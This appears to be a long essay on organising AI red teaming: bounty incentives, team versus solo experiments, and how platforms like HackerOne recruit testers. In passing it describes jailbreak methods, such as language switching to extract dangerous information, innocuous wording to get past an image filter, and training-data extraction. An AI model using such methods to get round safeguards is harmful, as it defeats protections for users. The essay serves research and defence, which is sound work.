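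Most of this sharing involves finished work or general knowledge, which hunters lose less by giving away than an unfinished lead like Ana's. The interviews don't show how often hunters share unfinished leads outside their own group. Five interviewees complained that the community's advice wasn't always useful, and two said that sharing was fairly recent. People who agree to talk to researchers may also be more sociable than other hunters.

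Hired security testers already work in teams, and some share their results with outsiders. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a red-team assessment that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, carried out on a critical infrastructure organisation at its request. A red-team assessment tests how well defenders notice and respond to an attack, as well as whether attackers can get in. CISA published the methods and lessons, in coordination with the organisation, so that other defenders could use them.

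Software testers and hackers look for security flaws in similar ways. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* builds on *Hackers vs. Testers*, a 2018 study by Votipka and colleagues that compared people who check software before release with hackers who examine it afterwards. Votipka and colleagues derived a common process from the two groups' work. A known sequence of steps makes it easier for one person to take over from another.

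Traditional security may be better organised for sharing than AI red teaming is. In 2025, the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a report on what generative AI red teaming can learn from cyber red teaming. According to OODA Loop's *Charting the Evolution of AI Red-Teaming Through a Cybersecurity Lens*, the institute urged business leaders to draw on decades of security experience to fix weaknesses in how AI red teams model threats, build tools and assess impact.

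*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which researchers at the institute co-wrote, reviews 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. Conventional teams can use large, well-maintained collections of tools, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, many of which anyone can inspect and improve. Most AI red-teaming tools are research code that nobody regularly maintains. The review covered published work, so it may have missed better tools that companies keep private, but other testers can't use those.

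Security researchers also have an established procedure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for telling the affected companies about a flaw and agreeing when to publish it. AI developers have used it less consistently. In one case, researchers found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which fixed it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* suggests that better coordination might have prevented this. Testers who cooperated only within their own company could still have missed the flaw, because the useful information was at another company.

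### What changes when the target is an AI system

Experts disagree about how closely AI red teaming should follow conventional security testing. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* treats prompt-based testing and conventional red teaming as distinct tests that need different expertise and can't replace each other. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues for treating AI red teaming as a branch of conventional red teaming, since attackers will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, whether in the model or in the software around it.

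The two views are compatible about sharing. If different flaws need different experts, someone who understands chatbots has even more reason to share findings with someone who understands order systems. Ana found her lead in the chatbot but needed Ben's knowledge of the software behind it.

AI systems also differ from ordinary software in three ways that affect how useful sharing is.

**Answers vary from run to run.** A chatbot may refuse a request four times and grant it the fifth, whereas an ordinary program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time. If Ana tries it three times, there is a 51% chance that every attempt fails, and she may conclude that it doesn't work. If she shares it and four colleagues also try it three times each, the chance that all fifteen attempts fail is under 4%.

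This is a reason for testers to share their results, including failures, as long as they record how many times they tried. A note that says only "doesn't work" could lead four people to give up on an attack that works. Variation also makes duplicates more useful. If Ben gets the same bad answer with Ana's prompt, the shop learns that her result was not a one-off.

**A technique may work on other prompts and other models.** One participant in the agent competition described earlier used a single approach successfully in 21 scenarios. A team with a fixed fee has good reason to share such a method. In a bounty, testers have more reason to keep it secret than a method that works only once. If Ana's lead worked on five shops' chatbots, each with a $1,000 bounty and the same odds, telling Ben would cost her an average of $500 instead of $100.

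Ordinary security flaws can also appear in more than one company's systems, which is why bug bounty hunters try published attacks on other companies. But companies can often fix these flaws with a small code change, while many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. A shared method for attacking AI models may therefore stay useful for longer, to attackers as well as testers.

Carry-over also makes duplicates harder to define. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends treating an unfixable weakness as a class and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability, as security databases already do. The shop could then pay for Ben's new version of an attack without counting it as a new class of weakness.

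**Whether the system has failed is often a matter of judgement.** A leaked address is clearly a failure, but people may disagree about a condescending answer. A second opinion helps in such cases, which is a reason to discuss results before reporting them. However, testers should write down their own verdicts first, because a confident colleague could talk them out of a valid complaint.

Paying only the first reporter works badly when failures are hard to define. Sixteen of the 24 bounty hunters recalled disagreeing with a company's evaluation of a bug, usually over whether it counted, how serious it was, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. Those bugs were mostly ordinary security flaws, and hunters will probably argue more over whether two rude answers from a model are the same flaw.

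### Obstacles inside organisations

A fixed salary doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Organization Matters* is based on interviews with 17 people in China who did, managed or worked closely with AI red teaming. More than half had less than a year's experience, and some were university researchers. The interviews show several ways cooperation can fail, but they can't show how common these failures are or how many flaws companies missed because of them.

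Teams can divide the work too narrowly. A tester at a social media company was one of four people, each responsible for a different set of banned keywords. They met to coordinate, but talked only about the words on their lists. Another tester's team also divided up its targets each day, but then reported back its results and worked out where and how to fix the problems.

One tester needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to feed to a model, and found that ChatGPT could rewrite a single false story into many versions. His colleagues adopted the technique, and he said they then began to lead the exercises against the defenders. This is one person's account of his own success, but it shows how useful a shared technique can be when testers aren't competing for a reward.

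Testers can also get too close to the developers. One interviewee said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for flaws suggested by the training method, and become less creative. Another remembered a manager telling the team to use their imaginations, since engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. That advice is risky for AI systems because many known weaknesses have no fix.

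Working with domain experts raised a different problem for a company building a chatbot for psychological therapy. It consulted psychologists, who knew their field but not how generative AI works. Their questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them. Many also became impatient with long questionnaires, so the company shortened them. The psychologists could have told the testers whether the chatbot's advice was clinically safe, but not how people would react to getting it from an AI.

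Few interviewees drew on research with users. When asked whom they were trying to protect, interviewees gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to the customers of one shopping platform. One company included ordinary users among its professional testers, but it chose especially aggressive ones and asked them to cause disruption. These users could help imitate an attacker, but they weren't there to represent someone who believes a false storm warning. The company's survey found that older people who encounter such false information are unlikely to trust the technology again.

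Late testing makes all of this harder. Eleven interviewees said testing came after developers had built the software, and four mentioned cases just before its release. By then, a serious finding can mean expensive work and a delayed launch. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team got into the systems behind a weather forecasting product and paused its sensors. The defenders couldn't fix the problem, and angry managers ordered the testers to stop.

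Red teams often have little power. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A pay rule that encourages testers to share leads with each other won't help much if their boss doesn't want to hear the result.

*Organization Matters* recommends involving users and starting red teaming earlier, when changes are cheaper, but it doesn't test either idea. Rules of engagement might also help. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* makes the client responsible for defining the scope and the results it wants, and for letting testers publish vulnerabilities after a grace period. A written right to finish its test would have strengthened the weather team's position, though a contract can't prevent informal pressure from a boss.

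## Whether teams find more than the same people working alone

A fixed fee or a sympathetic boss can get testers to share what they know, but testers who share may not find more flaws than they would have found separately. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals since the 1950s, and software engineers have run similar experiments on people checking documents for faults. The results are mostly unfavorable to teams, but some of the reasons don't apply to AI red teaming.

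### The right comparison

To measure what teamwork adds, an organiser needs two groups of the same size. One works as a team. The other is a nominal group, whose members work alone and whose results the organiser pools afterwards, counting each flaw once. Both need the same mix of skills and the same hours, tools and instructions. Teamwork then adds

distinct valid findings of the team − distinct valid findings of the nominal group

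and the answer can be negative.

A team's total is not enough to judge whether working together helped, because the total rises with the number and skill of the testers either way. In the shoe shop example, a security specialist and a lawyer working alone find three flaws each on average, and 5.50 distinct flaws when their lists are pooled. If they instead spent the week working together and found five, they would have found more than either would alone, but half a flaw fewer than they would by working separately and pooling their lists.

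Counting reports instead of distinct flaws would favor people working alone, because they file more duplicates. A one-hour meeting of four people uses four person-hours, which must count toward the team's total testing time. The reviewers who merge duplicates and reject false reports shouldn't know which group a report came from.

The coverage formula predicts the nominal group's total but not the team's. A team can beat the prediction if one member's lead helps another find something neither would have found alone. For example, Ana and Ben, the bounty hunters, had a 40% chance of getting the customer's address when they worked apart and a 90% chance when they worked together. A team can also fall short of the prediction if its members copy each other or spend their time talking.

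### Why brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas

In a 1957 book that promoted brainstorming, Osborn claimed that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. The following year, three psychologists tested this by giving people 12 minutes to come up with ideas, either alone or in groups of four. Four people working alone produced nearly twice as many different ideas between them as a group of four. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared groups with the same number of people working alone. The people working alone did better in 18 of them. The other four experiments, which all used pairs, found no difference.

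Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. In the first, 48 German schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest how to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Among those who expected the researchers to assess them individually, real groups of four averaged 32 distinct ideas and nominal groups averaged 84. Real groups also had fewer good ideas, 3 against 13, although the average quality was about the same.

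One possible cause was free riding, in which people leave the work to others. Boys who expected only a collective assessment produced less, but this happened in both kinds of group and explained little of the gap. Fear of criticism was another possible cause. In the second experiment, students working alone averaged about 47 ideas on a topic, but about 26 if they thought judges or fellow students would assess them. But the third experiment produced no clear evidence that this fear explained why groups did worse.

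The fourth experiment found a stronger cause. Sixty students worked in fours, and some of them sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when someone else was speaking. Diehl and Stroebe told some of these students to wait until nobody else was speaking before they spoke, and told others to ignore the lights.

| How the four people worked | Distinct ideas, on average |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
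| Apart, taking turns, able to hear each other | 38 |
| Apart, taking turns, unable to hear each other | 46 |
| Apart, with lights they could ignore | 103 |
| Apart, with no lights | 106 |

With only three groups in each condition, the differences among the first three rows could easily be chance, but the gap between those rows and the last two is too large for that. Having to wait for a turn roughly halved the number of ideas, even for people who couldn't hear anyone else. The groups weren't short of time, since talk filled only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people holding one idea in memory until they can speak may fail to develop the next.

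This is a serious warning for a red team that gathers round one screen while one person types. It applies much less to testers who have their own keyboards and share written notes, because they don't have to wait. Red teamers also rely on trying out their ideas, which people brainstorming about foreign workers could not do in a 15-minute session. A tester who tries an attack learns from the chatbot's answer and can pass a partial success to a colleague.

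In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl report that even the best remedies for waiting had only raised group members to the level they would have reached alone. They say group sessions remain popular partly because of an "illusion of group effectivity". If testers can have the same illusion, their belief that working together helped them is weak evidence that it did.

### Working alone first

A company may care more about finding one disastrous flaw than twenty minor ones. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, studied a similar goal in product design, where one excellent idea is worth more than a hundred decent ones. They had 44 students, in groups of four, think up products for the student market. In one condition, the groups worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, the students worked alone for ten minutes and then together for 20.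 Every student did both, which kept differences in ability from distorting the result.

Starting alone produced about three times as many ideas. The ideas were also slightly better on average, and the difference was larger for each group's best five. At least 20 business students rated the commercial value of each idea, and at least 44 potential customers said how likely they were to buy the product.

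Girotra and colleagues found that ideas closely resembling the one just before them, for example in type of product and main benefit, were worse on average. They were testing the claim, often made by advocates of brainstorming, that people improve on each other's ideas. Their measure would miss someone who returned to a suggestion from ten minutes earlier. The result may also tell us little about red teaming, because a partly successful attack, unlike a partly good product idea, gives colleagues information about the system.

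The students judged their own ideas poorly. Whichever way they had worked, the correlation between a group's ranking of its ideas and the independent ratings was below 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Students ranked ideas more accurately alone than as a group. An AI red team might therefore benefit from having people who didn't help find the flaws decide which are most serious.

The experiment compared two ways of including group work, and neither was a nominal group. It therefore supports starting alone, but it can't show that the 20 minutes together were better than another 20 minutes apart. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same research, in which the team that worked together throughout "significantly outperforms" the other arrangement at producing the best ideas. Because this finding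 reversed between versions, it deserves some caution, though the advantage in the number of ideas fits the earlier brainstorming experiments.

### Software inspections with and without meetings

Software inspection is closer to red teaming, because the reviewers are looking for real faults in other people's work. Traditionally, each reviewer reads the document alone, and then the team meets to review it together. In 1993, Lawrence Votta of AT&T reported that in 20 inspections of software designs, only about 5% of the faults were first found at the meeting. In a later study of more than 100 code inspections, also at AT&T, the figure was 33%. Many of those meetings found no new faults, while some produced as much as 80% of the faults.

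McCarthy, Porter and colleagues tried to explain the difference in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, and noticed that high figures went with particular developers. Some reviewers looked for faults while reading alone, but others read only to get to know the code and waited until the meeting to look for faults. The meeting therefore produced many discoveries without necessarily being a better way to make them. In the 40% of code inspections for which the researchers had notes, only 30% of the faults first found at a meeting came out of a visible group discussion. Reviewers may have spotted many of the others just because they were looking a second time.

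An AI red team could make the same mistake. If testers find ten new flaws during a joint session, the session looks valuable, even though they might have found a total of twelve by working alone in the same time.

To separate the two effects, McCarthy and colleagues ran an experiment in spring 1995 with 21 graduate students in teams of three. The students inspected two requirements documents. The one for a water-level monitor had 42 known faults, and the one for a car's cruise control had 26. Each inspection had two phases with the same time limit. Some teams read the document to prepare and then searched for faults at a meeting. Others searched alone and then met. The rest searched alone in both phases and never met, which made them nominal groups.

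| Share of known faults found | Prepare, then meet | Search alone, then meet | Search alone twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-level monitor | 38% (1 inspection) | 29% (1 inspection) | 47% (4 inspections) |
| Cruise control | 15% (4 inspections) | 23% (2 inspections) | 42% (1 inspection) |

McCarthy and colleagues give overall figures of 19%, 23% and 46%, which exaggerate the advantage of not meeting. Four of the five inspections without a meeting used the water-level document, on which every method did better, while four of the five in the first column used the harder document. The teams that never met still did best on both documents, but half the cells in the table contain a single inspection, and McCarthy and colleagues said they needed more data. The experiment later continued with 27 professional developers, and inspections without meetings still found more faults overall, because a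 second individual search turned up more new faults than a meeting did.

Meetings may have benefits that this count misses. Twelve of the 68 known faults turned up more often in inspections with meetings, but McCarthy and colleagues couldn't tell whether the meetings helped or the difference was due to chance. The count also didn't include the false reports that teams threw out. Throwing out false reports could be one of the best reasons for AI red teams to meet, because people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

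Reviewing a document also differs from red teaming because a document doesn't respond. Any careful reader can see its faults on the page, while a tester may need several exchanges with a chatbot to expose a flaw. Red teaming therefore offers more opportunity for one person to begin an attack and another to finish it.

An organiser could use the same design to test whether this happens. On the first day, all the testers would work alone. On the second, half the groups, chosen at random, would read each other's notes and talk, while the rest kept working alone. The organiser would compare how many new flaws each half found on the second day. Both halves would get a second day of testing, so only the sharing would differ.

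### AI exercises that used teams

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 manual exercises, and an appendix lists 14 as individual and five as team-based, leaving the other 19 unclassified. No exercise is on both lists, so the review doesn't identify a case in which organisers ran both forms on the same task, though Feffer and colleagues were studying instructions and weren't searching for such cases. The labels are also rough. The Stanford medical exercise counts as individual, even though its organisers deliberately put clinical and technical people at the same tables.

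One of the five team exercises took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how Humane Intelligence and a US government partner chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers among 457 people who enrolled in an online contest. Contestants tried to make chatbots give harmful food advice, muddle travel plans or reveal film spoilers. At the conference, the organisers divided the testers into two teams, which attacked office software and other AI products from four companies. The testers also judged how useful NIST's AI 600-1 was as a guide to the risks.

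According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, about 40 people took part over two days and found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards, or about three and a half per person. Kennedy and colleagues don't report the number of findings, and their pool had only 30 people. The figure of 40 may include others who attended, such as the companies' representatives.

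The full report on the exercise never came out, as a participant complained in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). Outsiders therefore can't check how much the 139 methods overlapped, how serious they were or how many took more than one person to find. In one example that did become public, Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. A tester who spoke one of those languages could have discovered this alone.

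The CAMLIS testers first competed for individual scores and then worked in teams, but comparing the two stages would not reliably show whether teamwork helped. The systems under test had changed between the stages. The organisers had also picked the people with the highest individual scores, some of whom had probably been lucky and would have done less well the next time in any case.

Feffer and colleagues' review gives fewer details of the other four. In a healthcare exercise that Balazadeh and colleagues described in 2025, 12 groups of three to five people (36 to 60 in total) worked at the same time. Participants had expertise in the field and open-ended instructions. Wen and colleagues reported in the same year on an exercise at an academic medical centre, where teams totalling fewer than 100 people looked for copyright problems. HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition organised by Schulhoff and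 colleagues, offered prizes for attacks on language models that are now several generations old. Li and colleagues' 2024 study ran for weeks and had people attack models over several turns of conversation.

The healthcare exercise gives an idea of how big a fair test would have to be. Its organisers could have asked six groups to work together and the members of the other six to work apart, but some groups would have done better than others anyway. Suppose that totals for groups working in the same way typically differ from their average by 30% (an invented figure). With six groups on each side, the organisers would have about a four in five chance of detecting a gap of around 50%, and smaller gaps would be harder to detect. To detect a gap of 20% as reliably, they would need about 36 groups on each side, or nearly 300 people in groups of four. Diehl and Stroebe managed with 12 groups in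 their first experiment because nominal groups produced more than twice as many ideas as real ones.

The organisers could manage with fewer people if each person worked both ways, as Girotra and colleagues' students did. They would need two similar systems to test, and would have to vary which way of working came first, because testers improve with practice. A company that runs red-team exercises every month could also build up the numbers gradually.

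### Giving both groups the same brief

A fair test must also give teams and individuals the same instructions, because changing the brief alone changed the attack success rate in simulations by Feffer and colleagues. They started with five briefs that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had used with human testers. An AI model rewrote each brief for three types of harm and three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against the five target models, and another AI model judged the answers.

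| Feature of the brief | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| No definition of harm | 18.7% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Names a broad type of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower type | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |

These differences are big enough to mislead a company. Suppose a team and a nominal group are equally good and make 200 attempts each. The nominal group succeeds 14.9% of the time, or about 30 times. The team has a brief that raises its rate to 19.2%, so it succeeds about 38 times. The company might attribute the team's lead of more than a quarter to teamwork, although it came from the brief.

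The company couldn't avoid the problem by using one brief everywhere, because the best brief depended on the harm and the target model. Attacks worked best for psychological harm when the brief named one specific harm, but for harm to people's autonomy when it stayed general. On one of the older target models, the success rate for autonomy harms fell from 23.8% with the broadest wording to 9.7% with the most specific.

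The attackers in these simulations were AI models, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for people, who can ask what an unclear brief means or ignore it. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns with a more advanced attacker, but they say that simulations can't replace studies of human testers. The researchers deliberately varied only the type of harm and the level of detail. Length and definitions came from the original briefs, which also differed in other ways.

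Even if teams and solo testers start with the same written instructions, team members soon learn more because they brief each other. A tester who shows a teammate a successful attack is providing a worked example, and in the simulations, briefs with worked examples were associated with higher success rates. Some of a team's advantage might therefore come from good examples, which a company could also give to people who work alone. An organiser could check this with a third group of testers who never meet but receive a written list of successful attacks each evening. If this group did as well as the teams, the examples would explain the teams' advantage, and the company could do without the meetings.

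### A fair reading of HackerOne's claim

HackerOne claims that collaboration is often more important in AI red teaming than in traditional security testing. Testing this claim would require measuring how much teamwork adds in both fields. If teams found 20% more flaws than nominal groups when testing chatbots, but 50% more when testing ordinary software, the claim would be false even though collaboration was useful in AI red teaming.

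The claim could still be right, since chatbots are unpredictable and attack methods can be reused, which gives testers plenty to tell each other. The older experiments don't rule out benefits from this sharing, because their participants had no responsive system to attack and few chances to finish what a colleague had started. But those experiments do undermine the assumption that people find more just because they are in a room together.

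The claim is most convincing if "collaboration" means sharing leads, failed attempts and doubtful cases, and least convincing if it means testing side by side all day. Testers can do most of this sharing without working side by side much. They could begin alone, keep written notes that include attacks that only partly worked, and then read each other's notes. They could meet when a lead needs someone else's skills or when they disagree about a verdict. The drawback is that two testers may both waste hours on the same dead end on the first day.

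## How hacker platforms recruit, select and pay AI testers

The shoe shop doesn't employ twenty testers who could work alone for a day and then read each other's notes, but it can hire them through a platform such as HackerOne, which also runs the test. The platform then strongly influences who tests, what they look for and whether they gain anything by cooperating.

### One engagement from request to report

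According to HackerOne's brochure for its AI red-teaming service, the shop would first say which systems testers may attack and which failures worry it most. HackerOne would then build a threat model, which describes who might misuse the chatbot, how, and what damage they could cause. It would write a test plan from that model and only then look for testers with suitable skills. The preparation takes about a week.

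The threat model comes before the invitations, so it limits who gets one. If it lists only leaked addresses and wrong refunds, nobody has a reason to look for a consumer lawyer or a Polish speaker.

Rice and colleagues advise organisers to accept only adults, get their explicit consent to see offensive material, offer regular mental-health support and encourage breaks. They also advise telling testers about the system's purpose, safeguards and limits before they start. They recommend 15 to 60 days of testing, though a few clients kept testing with no end date. HackerOne now sells testing periods of 15 or 30 days. Its staff triage reports as they arrive, then take about a week to match the findings to the client's risks. HackerOne also checks the fixes the client makes to its chatbot.

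Rice and colleagues favour paying testers a fixed fee for taking part, plus rewards for particular results. They call this the most effective arrangement but give no amounts and no results from the alternatives. The fee should at least make recruitment easier, since a lawyer who has never filed a bug report is unlikely to give up two weeks for a small chance of a bounty.

Adding a fee does not reduce what a tester loses by sharing a lead unless the shop also cuts the bounty. Ana, the bounty hunter with a promising lead, lost an average of $100 by sharing it when the bounty was $1,000. If the shop adds a $500 fee and keeps the bounty, she still loses $100. If it adds the fee and cuts the bounty to $200, she loses only $20. But a smaller bounty also gives testers less reason to keep trying once the easy flaws have been found.

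### How many AI testers there are

Rice and colleagues wrote that more than 750 active hackers on HackerOne specialised in testing AI, and that more than 90 had taken part in its AI red teams. The pool of specialists was thus roughly eight times as large as the group HackerOne had used.

By early 2024, over 200 hackers had reported more than 1,200 flaws in AI systems since January 2023 and earned over $230,000 in bounties, according to Security Informed. They averaged about six reports each and $190 per report. These totals include bug bounties and penetration tests as well as red-team exercises, so their growth doesn't mean that the number of red teamers had doubled.

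More recent figures are much larger. HackerOne paid out more than $2.1 million for AI flaws in the year to June 2025, over four times as much as the year before, according to SecurityBrief US. In HackerOne's *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025), 19% of the hackers surveyed worked on AI systems, up from 9%, and valid AI reports had risen 210% in a year. HackerOne (2026) put the rise over two years at 222%. If both figures count the same things, valid AI reports rose by only about 4% in the second year.

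HackerOne's whole community has more than two million members, according to Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025). Far fewer seem to earn money from it. The platform paid $81 million in bounties in the year to June 2025 and reports average earnings of $39,500 per researcher. If that average covers everyone it paid, about 2,050 researchers earned bounties, or roughly one member in a thousand.

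### Getting an invitation

Most AI red teams on HackerOne are private, so a tester needs an invitation. The company advertises a pool ranked "by reputation and results", which favours people who have already filed good reports. Testers can also be recruited through contests. In HackerOne's contest with Hack The Box, 72 entrants solved everything and could serve as a shortlist, and the organisers of the CAMLIS exercise invited people who had scored well online. For sensitive work, HackerOne has a vetting scheme called Clear.

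Each of these filters is reasonable, but reputation and contest scores favour people who resemble the hackers already on the platform. A pharmacist has no record of bug reports and little reason to enter a contest about extracting secret strings. HackerOne could still recruit a pharmacist for a particular client, but no one would find them through its ranking.

### Snap's image generator

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, used HackerOne to test its first product for generating images from text. Many Snapchat users are young, and Snap was worried about eight kinds of image, including violence, sex, self-harm and eating disorders. According to HackerOne, 21 testers from around the world took part. The company Clear screened them for age and identity, and they completed a survey on how well they tolerated offensive material. The platform blurred harmful images until a tester chose to view them.

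Snap turned its content rules into a list of more than 100 "flags", each a detailed description of a forbidden image with a bounty for producing it. When several testers produced the same image, the most realistic version won the bounty, and the others could earn bonuses for data that Snap fed back into its model. Snap also removed flags once someone had captured them. This kept testers from duplicating each other's work, but gave them less reason to look for another way to produce the same image.

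A second round had only ten flags, which Snap knew would be harder and offered more money for. Only four of the 21 testers captured any. This supports using a large team better than HackerOne's usual argument does, because a random five of the 21 would have had a 30% chance of including none of those four. For a random ten, the chance would have been about 5%. HackerOne doesn't report whether the four captured different flags, so each may have added little to what the others found.

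Most of the successful attacks described a scene in innocent-sounding words that the model didn't treat as harmful. Ilana Arbisser, who led AI safety at Snap, was surprised that many testers knew little about AI and succeeded through creativity and persistence. Snap could therefore recruit people who weren't machine-learning specialists. But the account doesn't compare these testers with specialists, so it can't show that knowledge of AI made no difference.

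HackerOne also calls global diversity "crucial" for covering harmful images across cultures. This is hard to believe as it stands, because Snap had listed in advance which images counted as flags. A tester from Jakarta might have found a new way to produce one of them, but would not have captured a flag with an image that is offensive only in Indonesia. Cultural knowledge would have helped more when Snap was writing the list.

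The exercise also did not measure how often ordinary users would see such images. In HackerOne's *Celebrating 10 Years of Partnership*, Arbisser says Snap uses red teaming to learn what is possible, not necessarily what is likely.

### Twitter's bias bounty

In 2021, Twitter ran a contest that let the public choose which harms to look for in the program it used to crop pictures. Users had complained that the program favoured white faces, and Twitter's own tests had confirmed that it treated people unequally. The company published the code and offered prizes for finding further biases. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter during the week the contest was open (Twitter, 2021).

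Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the winning entries. The first-prize winner altered faces and showed that the program favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine ones. The runner-up showed that it rarely picked out people with white hair, and also studied group photos that included people with disabilities. Another entrant found that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes, and a fourth found that it favoured emojis with lighter skin. Other entries looked at veterans and religious groups, which Twitter's earlier work had not covered.

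This is good evidence that outsiders can widen the list of harms. Twitter also credits the diversity of the community, whose "lived experiences" it says let them find problems the company would have missed. It reports that entrants came from around the world and that some successful ones had no expertise in machine learning. But it doesn't say who found what, so we can't tell whether an Arabic speaker found the bias against Arabic script or whether an older entrant found the bias against white hair. The top two entries both found the age bias, and other submissions also overlapped.

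Kayser-Bril criticised the pay in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*. Five winners shared $7,000 and about 25 other entrants got nothing, although a member of Twitter's ethics team said finding all these biases would have taken the company a year. Kayser-Bril contrasts the winners' average of $1,400 with a typical security bounty of over $10,000, but HackerOne's average in the year to June 2025 was $1,090, less than the Twitter winners received. The risk of getting nothing is the more serious objection. Spread over more than 30 entries, the prize money came to less than $235 each, which won't attract many people who need the income.

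### A worldwide pool from one profession

HackerOne describes its community as "far from homogeneous", and its members are geographically diverse. In its 2025 report, 22% are in India, 15% in the United States and 4% in the United Kingdom. The 20 countries with the most members account for 76% of the community, and the rest live in about 134 others. A client who needs speakers of Hindi, Turkish or Portuguese has a good chance of finding them on the platform.

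The community is much less varied by profession. Of the roughly 1,820 hackers who answered the survey, 44% called themselves independent security researchers and 38% cybersecurity professionals. About a tenth were students. HackerOne mentions a pharmacist and an assembly-line worker as examples of unconventional backgrounds, but each occupation made up 0.1% of the sample, or one or two people.

The survey may slightly understate the variety of backgrounds. Thirty-one per cent of respondents hack for only one to nine hours a week, so some of the "independent security researchers" may have other main jobs, such as teaching or accounting. The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. Even so, a client who needs clinicians can't count on finding them among twenty testers picked at random from this pool.

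Age also limits who the platform can supply. HackerOne says its hackers are 26 on average, with a growing share in their thirties and forties and some in their fifties. The shoe shop, which wanted people in their seventies to judge whether its chatbot was condescending, would have to recruit them elsewhere. The profile doesn't report sex, so a client can't use it to check whether the platform could supply a team balanced between men and women.

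Four fifths of the pool work in the same trade, so they have likely learned from the same published reports and practised on the same kinds of target. In the coverage formula, they are A-specialists from 154 countries. Coming from different countries would help them find flaws that depend on language or local custom, but would perhaps help very little in finding the five false statements about consumer law.

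### Other crowds for hire

Bugcrowd, a rival platform, sells access to a "diverse external crowd" and advises companies to add it to their own red teams every week or month. It says that teams with diverse identities, thinking and skills find more ways to attack a system, because some successful attacks combine several sensitive subjects, such as race, sexuality and politics, and a team needs members who can think of them. This is plausible, but Bugcrowd offers no figures to support it and has a commercial interest in the claim.

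Gray Swan, a security startup, runs open competitions that people can enter before proving their skill. In the agent competition described earlier, successful attacks cost less than $5 each in prizes, against about $190 per report in HackerOne's early totals. This comparison overstates the contest's cost advantage, since many of its successful attacks were near copies and software did most of the checking. Open entry also doesn't guarantee a varied result, as 50 people made most of the attempts.

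HackerOne's brochure quotes a similar figure from Anthropic, which had 339 people spend about 3,700 hours trying to break through its safeguards, an average of about 11 hours each. A prospective client can see from this how much effort an open challenge can attract, but not what a smaller or differently chosen group would have found.

### Experts by invitation

OpenAI has recruited many of its outside testers directly. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company first decides which subjects need testing and then looks for people who know them. For GPT-4, a language model, it gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the risk of the model acting on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and bias mattered more. The paper adds that a team's ideal make-up may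 also vary by education, sex, age, location and language.

This method can reach experts, such as pharmacists, whom a hacker ranking would miss. For example, scientists tested whether OpenAI's o1 models could write laboratory protocols, a task most bounty hunters could not do. Ahmad and colleagues expect the need for such experts to grow because judging a more capable model's answers takes more knowledge.

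OpenAI's staff generally set the first priorities because they know the model best. Outside experts can then widen the list, but if nobody at OpenAI thought of a field, there may be no expert from that field to suggest it. Ahmad and colleagues say that outside testers increase trust by reducing conflicts of interest. This benefit is limited when the developer chooses the testers and decides what they may see. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that testers with research or business interests gain an unfair advantage from early access, and that the work may particularly harm members of marginalised groups.

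Their paper describes useful discoveries, including that a voice model sometimes imitated the user's voice. It doesn't compare invited experts with a hired crowd, so the case for inviting experts relies on examples.

### Public events

DEF CON has let visitors attack AI models on the spot. At its 2023 contest, one Stanford computer science student entered five times and got two of the four winning scores, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* (2023). Participants still found a range of faults, such as discrimination against a job candidate because of caste.

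The task at the 2024 event was harder. In an account published by CSET, the winner of the prize for best single submission explains that participants had to show that a language model called OLMo behaved worse than stated in its published description. They needed statistics rather than a single bad answer, and a panel of judges assessed their reports.

The winner's first accepted report was about a request for dangerous information that succeeded after the winner switched between Japanese and Korean. On the second day, the organisers required submissions to be in English because the judges had trouble grading other languages. Under that rule, the same report might have earned nothing. In Singapore's exercises, some models failed more often outside English, so the rule probably hid real flaws. A platform that recruits in 154 countries will have the same problem if its triage staff can't read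 what the testers send.

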